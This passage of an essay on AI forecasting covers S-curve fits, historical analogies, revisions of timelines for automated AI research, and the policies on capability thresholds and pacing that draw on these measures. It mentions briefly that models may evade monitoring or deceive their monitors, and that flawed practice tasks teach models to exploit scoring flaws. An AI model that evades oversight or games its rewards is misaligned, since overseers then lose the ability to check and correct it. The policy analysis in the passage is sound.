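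A forecaster who extends AI trends measured over five or six years should therefore allow for a wide range of outcomes on both sides of the trend. The results give little reason to shift the central estimate. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts of up to 11 years. Over longer periods, progress was slightly slower than predicted, though fewer technologies had records long enough to test.

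"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" used 33 years of data on solar modules and gave a 5% chance that their price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. Its parameters imply a median price of about $0.15 per watt in 2030, but modules were already selling for around $0.10 per watt in 2024.

Forecasts of technological progress can be based on research or production instead of the calendar. Wright's law, the best-known rule of this kind, holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that in the vast majority of cases the law's errors had the same sign as those of a simple time trend and were about as large. The two rules make nearly the same prediction when production grows exponentially. They would diverge if production slowed, which is the case that matters for AI if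 spending on compute levels off, but the historical record is least informative about that case.

### Guessing the ceiling from the early curve

Many people accept that a technology eventually follows an S-curve and fit one to estimate the ceiling, but early data barely constrain that estimate, as with METR's time horizons. The table shows two logistic curves that both start at 1 and almost double each year at first.

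| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 24 | 31 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 |

After three years the two curves differ by 6%, less than the measurement error in most capability estimates, but one curve's ceiling is ten times the other's. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) argues more generally that a fit to the early part of an S-curve is too uncertain to be very useful, although that is when a forecast would be most valuable.

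The errors also tend to put the ceiling too low. *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of the field, warns that fitting programs tend to level the curve off as early and as low as the settings allow. It recommends choosing the fit with the highest ceiling, which usually means giving recent data more weight. Theodore Modis, who thinks he may have fitted more S-curves than anyone else, estimated in 2005 that internet use would level off at around 72%, though he called the figure notional. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, note that it has since reached about 92% in the United States and is still rising. Internet use was also an easier case than AI capability, because a share of the population can't exceed 100%, while AI capability has no known maximum.

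An S-curve fitted to AI progress before that progress visibly starts to level off therefore shouldn't change a forecast. Any ceiling the curve does show is more likely to be too low than too high.

### Do the cases apply to AI?

Critics of historical analogies object that people choose the cases that suit them. The three plateaus are famous because progress stopped, so they can't show how often technologies stall. People can also choose the measure that suits them, since the same chips count as a failure if judged by clock speed and a success if judged by number of transistors.

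The larger sample has selection problems too. Farmer and Lafond took whatever records they could find, and 39 of their 53 technologies are chemicals or metals. They dropped another 13 that they judged weren't improving, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. They based this judgment on each technology's full record, which a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had. Their results therefore understate the risk that a promising technology fails to improve.

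Their data also cover only costs, so they could include the price of a transistor, which kept falling, but not airliner speed or clock speed. The sample is therefore better evidence that last year's AI capabilities will keep getting cheaper than that the best systems will keep improving. Even for prices, AI is outside the tested range. Only five of the 53 technologies got more than about 12% cheaper a year. The price of DNA sequencing fell fastest, by a factor of 2.3 a year, compared with 5 to 10 for the price of a given AI capability.

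Past technologies are a better guide to how AI progress could stall than to how likely it is to stall. In both engineering cases, the trend showed little sign of slowing until shortly before it ended, but the cost of continuing it was rising. For AI, the equivalent warning would be rising costs for chips, electricity and financing. It also matters whether developers have another way to reach the same goal. AI laboratories found one when they moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning, much as chip designers moved from faster clocks to more cores. A new method can fail to improve some kinds of work, which for AI may be the tasks that no program can grade.

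### Is AI progress inevitable?

Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off, but argues that one with steeper growth always replaces it, so overall progress remains exponential. Modis answers that exponential growth is only the middle of a larger S-curve. Fisher and Severini think this dispute is as much about history as about technology. They object that both writers force very different processes into one shape and then treat the shape as an explanation. They also cite an early precedent, the historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 extrapolated from the growth of coal output and predicted that the pace of progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

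Fisher and Severini argue that someone who calls transformative AI inevitable has to be certain of three things: that machines can have general intelligence, that long-run patterns of history will continue, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Nobody can be certain of these, so their argument against inevitability succeeds. It gives much weaker support to the claim that transformative AI is far off. To support that possibility, they cite the finding that research productivity halves about every 13 years, but chips improved steadily for decades while research productivity fell.

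Companies and governments that believe AI is inevitable will race to build it first, which makes the belief more likely to come true. If progress depends partly on such decisions, decisions can also end it, as happened in the United States when Congress stopped funding its supersonic airliner program. Forecasters should therefore assign some probability to a plateau that people choose, and they can't estimate that probability by fitting a curve to past capability scores.

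## How forecasters and safety policies use these measures

Between early 2025 and late 2026, several well-known forecasters moved their dates for automated AI research later and then earlier again. Because they gave their reasons, we can examine which measures prompted the changes and whether those measures proved informative. Hardly any of the long-range forecasts have come due, and the revisions don't show that the latest dates are right. The best evidence of whether the measures were informative therefore comes from short-range predictions, such as a test score by a certain month.

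### The GPT-5 disappointment

The public reception of a new model is weak evidence of the rate of progress, because how big a release seems depends on how recently the last one came out. GPT-5's name led people to expect a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but Wildeford points out in *GPT-5* that OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 had already shocked people in between. GPT-5 was a large advance over GPT-4 but a small one over o3. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, later said in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) that GPT-5 was right on the existing capability trend but "a massive flop" in the public imagination.

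Greenblatt published his forecast update just after GPT-5's release, but he told a reader of the Redwood Research blog that the main reason for it was METR's time horizon, not GPT-5. At the start of 2025, he gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance by the start of 2029 and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. In August he lowered these to 15% and 45%, because horizons had grown faster than in earlier years but not nearly as fast as he had thought plausible.

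At the time, Greenblatt expected horizons to double every 170 days or so and reach two weeks of work around the start of 2028. He gave only a 25% chance that models would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by then, which would require a doubling every 96 days. METR's November 2026 estimate of the doubling time, 3.6 months (about 110 days), is closer to that faster pace. With a doubling every 110 days, public models would go from 27 hours to two working weeks by about May 2027, eight months ahead of his forecast, although METR measured the 27 hours on a different set of tasks. The time horizon was a good measure to watch, but Greenblatt was wrong to expect its growth to slow.

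### The long timelines of 2025

That year, many others also moved their forecasts to later dates. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the predicted arrival of strong artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human-level abilities in all areas, moved from July 2031 to November 2033. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026), recorded that January, explains much of the change in terms of returns per dollar. More than two thirds of the improvement in reasoning models seemed to come from letting them think for longer, and the world didn't have enough chips to repeat that increase in thinking time. Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning used compute very inefficiently added to the pessimism. People had also hoped that training on mathematics and code would make models good at messier work, such as organising an event, but it mostly hadn't.

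Opinion had already begun to reverse when Wiblin recorded the episode. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected them to need another decade. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Claude Opus 4.5 had made it practical to hand whole software projects to an AI. By July, Wiblin thought that more scaling and reinforcement learning had worked again, and that letting models think for longer had contributed less than people had believed.

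In January, Wiblin had already recognized the weakness of the argument from returns per dollar, noting that laboratories had always found something new to scale up once the last method hit diminishing returns. The worry about messy work has held up better. In July, he still counted it among the four biggest open questions, and later tests by METR and Epoch AI found the same gap.

### Cotra's twenty-four hours

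On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. She started from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and she raised that a little because recent growth looked faster.

Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative, and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by December. Besides citing the new estimate, she argued that a year-long software project is mostly a collection of shorter jobs, whereas a one-hour debugging job is nearly impossible to divide among several people. If AI agents can reliably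 do 80-hour tasks and keep good records, they might manage much longer projects without any further gain in ability, which would sharply raise the measured horizon.

It isn't clear that she was right to retract her January forecast. METR's November figure of 27 hours comes from different tasks, but it is within her original range and far below 100 hours, so the forecast looks better now than it did in February. The estimate that changed her mind was also very uncertain, as she noted. When a test has nearly run out of hard tasks, its results can justify more uncertainty about the pace, but not much confidence in a forecast four times as high.

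She also kept her estimate of a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, writing that she no longer saw a solid trend ruling it out. METR's assessment of Anthropic, where AI still mostly worked alongside people, suggests that this won't happen in the remaining weeks of the year.

### Grading a scenario

The AI Futures Project has the most detailed record because it published numbers early. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described a future in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered that the most likely year, though their median dates were later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) then compared the scenario with actual events.

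| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth of METR's 80% time horizon | Central path of the group's model | 1.04 times as fast |

Overall, they judged that progress on the numerical measures had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised this to about 75% in July when more data came in. Respondents to a separate survey of forecasters made a similar mix of errors. They expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the best score was 81%. They also predicted only about half of the AI companies' actual combined revenue. The SWE-bench miss is the least worrying for someone with short timelines, because some of the benchmark's remaining tasks rejected correct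 solutions.

Growth in time horizons looks either on schedule or a third too slow, depending on which prediction it is compared with. Horizons grew at only 0.66 times the pace predicted by the group's original published graph, which contained an error.

### From time horizons to a measured acceleration

The table shows the median dates that two of the group's forecasters gave for the Automated Coder, the milestone at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI.

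| Forecast | Main evidence behind the change | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Faster growth in time horizons | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Coding speed-up and revenue added | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The clearest case of returns per researcher changing a forecast is an earlier, separate revision of the dates in the first row. According to Wiblin, the group's first model did not account for improvements getting harder to find, and including this pushed the dates back by one to two years.

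In April, the AI Futures Project shortened its estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, lowering this requirement brings his forecast forward by about six months, which is a sizeable part of his revision.

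The difficulty of placing that line led the group to look for other measures. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* introduced one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the part that grows exponentially is the uplift minus 1:

uplift after t months = 1 + (u − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here u is today's uplift and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo put u at 2, d at 5, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The gain from AI, which is the uplift minus 1, then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. (His overall median in the table comes from a fuller model.) If today's uplift were 1.2, the top of the range in METR's study of developers, the date would be May 2029. If it were 4, as Anthropic's engineers reported, the date would be September 2027. The threshold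 to reach is clearer for coding uplift than for the time horizon, but nobody knows today's uplift well.

All three methods, based on horizons, uplift and revenue, gave similar dates, and the group said it felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, it revised its forecasts again after METR found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This milestone is harder to reach than the Automated Coder. It requires AI researchers so capable that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who forecast the earliest dates, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

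The forecasters estimate that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's distribution put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. A result that surprising means either the model was wrong or the measurement is too high. Lifland and colleagues mostly explore the first possibility. They keep only the simulated futures in which the speed-up reaches 1.7, and the median date in those is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations in the same post give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

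Keeping only those futures treats 1.7 as correct, although METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3, with AI responsible for only part of it. A forecaster who thinks the lower figure is about as likely should end up between the group's August and November dates. In February, the speed-up from AI was one of the measures that lagged behind the scenario, but by November the forecasters put it five months ahead. No other measure moved their dates as much, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence for it.

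### What danger depends on

Several factors besides an earlier date make AI more dangerous. A system's level of capability determines what it can do, such as whether it can break into a well-defended network or deceive the people who monitor it. The speed of the last stretch of progress determines how long people have to respond, and the cost of access determines how many people can use a dangerous capability.

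*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) is mainly about speed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued there that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention has time to keep up. When models improve faster, the results of equally good tests are more out of date by the time they arrive. Suppose that testing a model thoroughly takes three months. If horizons double every seven months, the newest model will have a horizon 1.3 times as long as the tested one when the results arrive. If they double every 3.6 months, it will be 1.8 times as long, and if they double every 1.8 months, 3.2 times.

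The cost of using a given AI capability can keep falling even when the best models stop improving. Suppose an AI system can already carry out a damaging cyberattack, but each attack uses $100,000 of computing. If the price of a given capability keeps falling 5- to 10-fold a year, as it recently has, the same attack will cost between $1,000 and $4,000 in two years, even if no laboratory trains a better model. A criminal group that couldn't have paid for one attack could then pay for dozens, though charts of the best models' ability would show no change.

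Whether this happens depends on why the frontier slowed. If chips are scarce, prices may stop falling too, as the rise in chip rents in 2026 suggests. If companies have chosen not to train larger models, their engineers may instead work on making existing ones cheaper. A company can also refuse to serve attackers, but not once anyone can download the model. Defenders benefit from low prices as well, and a pause at the frontier gives them time to fix the weaknesses that current models can find. The overall effect could go either way, and an index of the best models would not show it.

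### Anthropic's threshold

Safety policies have begun to use some of these measures as triggers. Cotra describes a threshold in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. Anthropic counts AI as having dramatically accelerated progress when two conditions hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capability to grow twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
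- AI's automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In its stock market filing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra concluded that it already had.

Her reading is plausible, but the choice of baseline raises some doubt. METR's estimate of 1.9 uses a baseline that includes Anthropic's slow period, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, which would give a lower ratio. However, the company only has to expect a doubling, and it evidently thinks one is close. METR's estimate is too uncertain to show whether the true ratio is above or below 2.

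A threshold of this kind gives some warning that the last stage of progress toward transformative AI may be fast. It doesn't limit the level of capability, which could rise indefinitely at 1.9 times the old pace without crossing the threshold, and it doesn't account for the cost of access. It also wouldn't apply to an equally fast acceleration that came from buying more chips, although people would have just as little time to respond.

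### A shared limit on perplexity

Pachocki's proposal concerns the level. When he published OpenAI's perplexity data, he suggested that companies agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects the current practice to become less reliable as models improve. Before making this proposal, he had written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports.

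Perplexity measures a result regardless of who or what produced it, so it captures better algorithms, which a limit on training compute would miss. A METR employee quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase prefers perplexity because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave an example of how a limit based on perplexity alone can fail. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal capability scale, while o3 scored 149. A limit set between their losses would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

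Kaplan also expects that limiting only pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. A practice task with flawed scoring can teach a model to exploit flaws. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments and has evidence that defective ones contributed to recent incidents. According to Lorica, Anthropic also replied that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

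OpenAI's history supports the objection. Its models improved greatly through reinforcement learning in the years when its pretraining loss barely fell. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn one into a Superhuman AI Researcher. They still support the limit because an incomplete rule would slow progress somewhat and companies could add to it later. This is reasonable if companies do add to it. But if the limit became a substitute for stricter rules, the shift towards reinforcement learning could leave people less safe than before.

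Companies could also evade the limit. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, and its perplexity on that text would be infinite because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. An auditor would catch this trick but might miss a subtler one.

Even companies that report honestly would need a common unit for loss. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the average loss per token. A model as good as OpenAI's best that used 20% more tokens for the same text would have a loss of 0.63 instead of 0.76, and would already have passed the window where Pachocki expects new capabilities. Measuring loss per byte of text would solve this problem.

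A harder problem arises when a limit ends, because companies would have kept discovering improvements they weren't allowed to use and could then apply them all at once. If gw is right about OpenAI's backlog, the sudden fall in its loss in 2026 shows what this might look like. A rule meant to prevent a fast last stretch could therefore cause one, so Larsen and colleagues would also like to limit the search for better algorithms.

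Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The first would reflect gains from reinforcement learning, and the last resembles Anthropic's own threshold. A binding limit on any measure would make that measure less useful to forecasters. If companies held their loss at 0.70 to comply, forecasters could no longer use a flat curve to judge what those companies could do.

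### Six weeks and two to three days

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, set out principles for legislation and described steps that Anthropic was taking on its own. Parekh (2026) summarises the main points in the newsletter *AI*. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days.

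Using its forecasting model, the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the training run that starts in January can use six more weeks of improvements in algorithms and data. The new model will arrive later, but it should be better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November.

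A waiting period has a larger effect because it recurs with every new model and interrupts the loop in which AI improves AI.

| Waiting period, applied throughout | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These medians have wide uncertainty, and the second row generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The later milestone moves further because more generations of models, each with its own wait, come before it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once AI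 begins improving itself, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks.

If the training delay makes Anthropic's next model come out six weeks later than it otherwise would have, charts of capability or loss against release date may show a flat stretch in 2027. Someone who didn't know about the delay could mistake the flat stretch for another technical barrier to progress, although Lifland estimates that the delay would have postponed the arrival of dangerous capabilities by less than a week.
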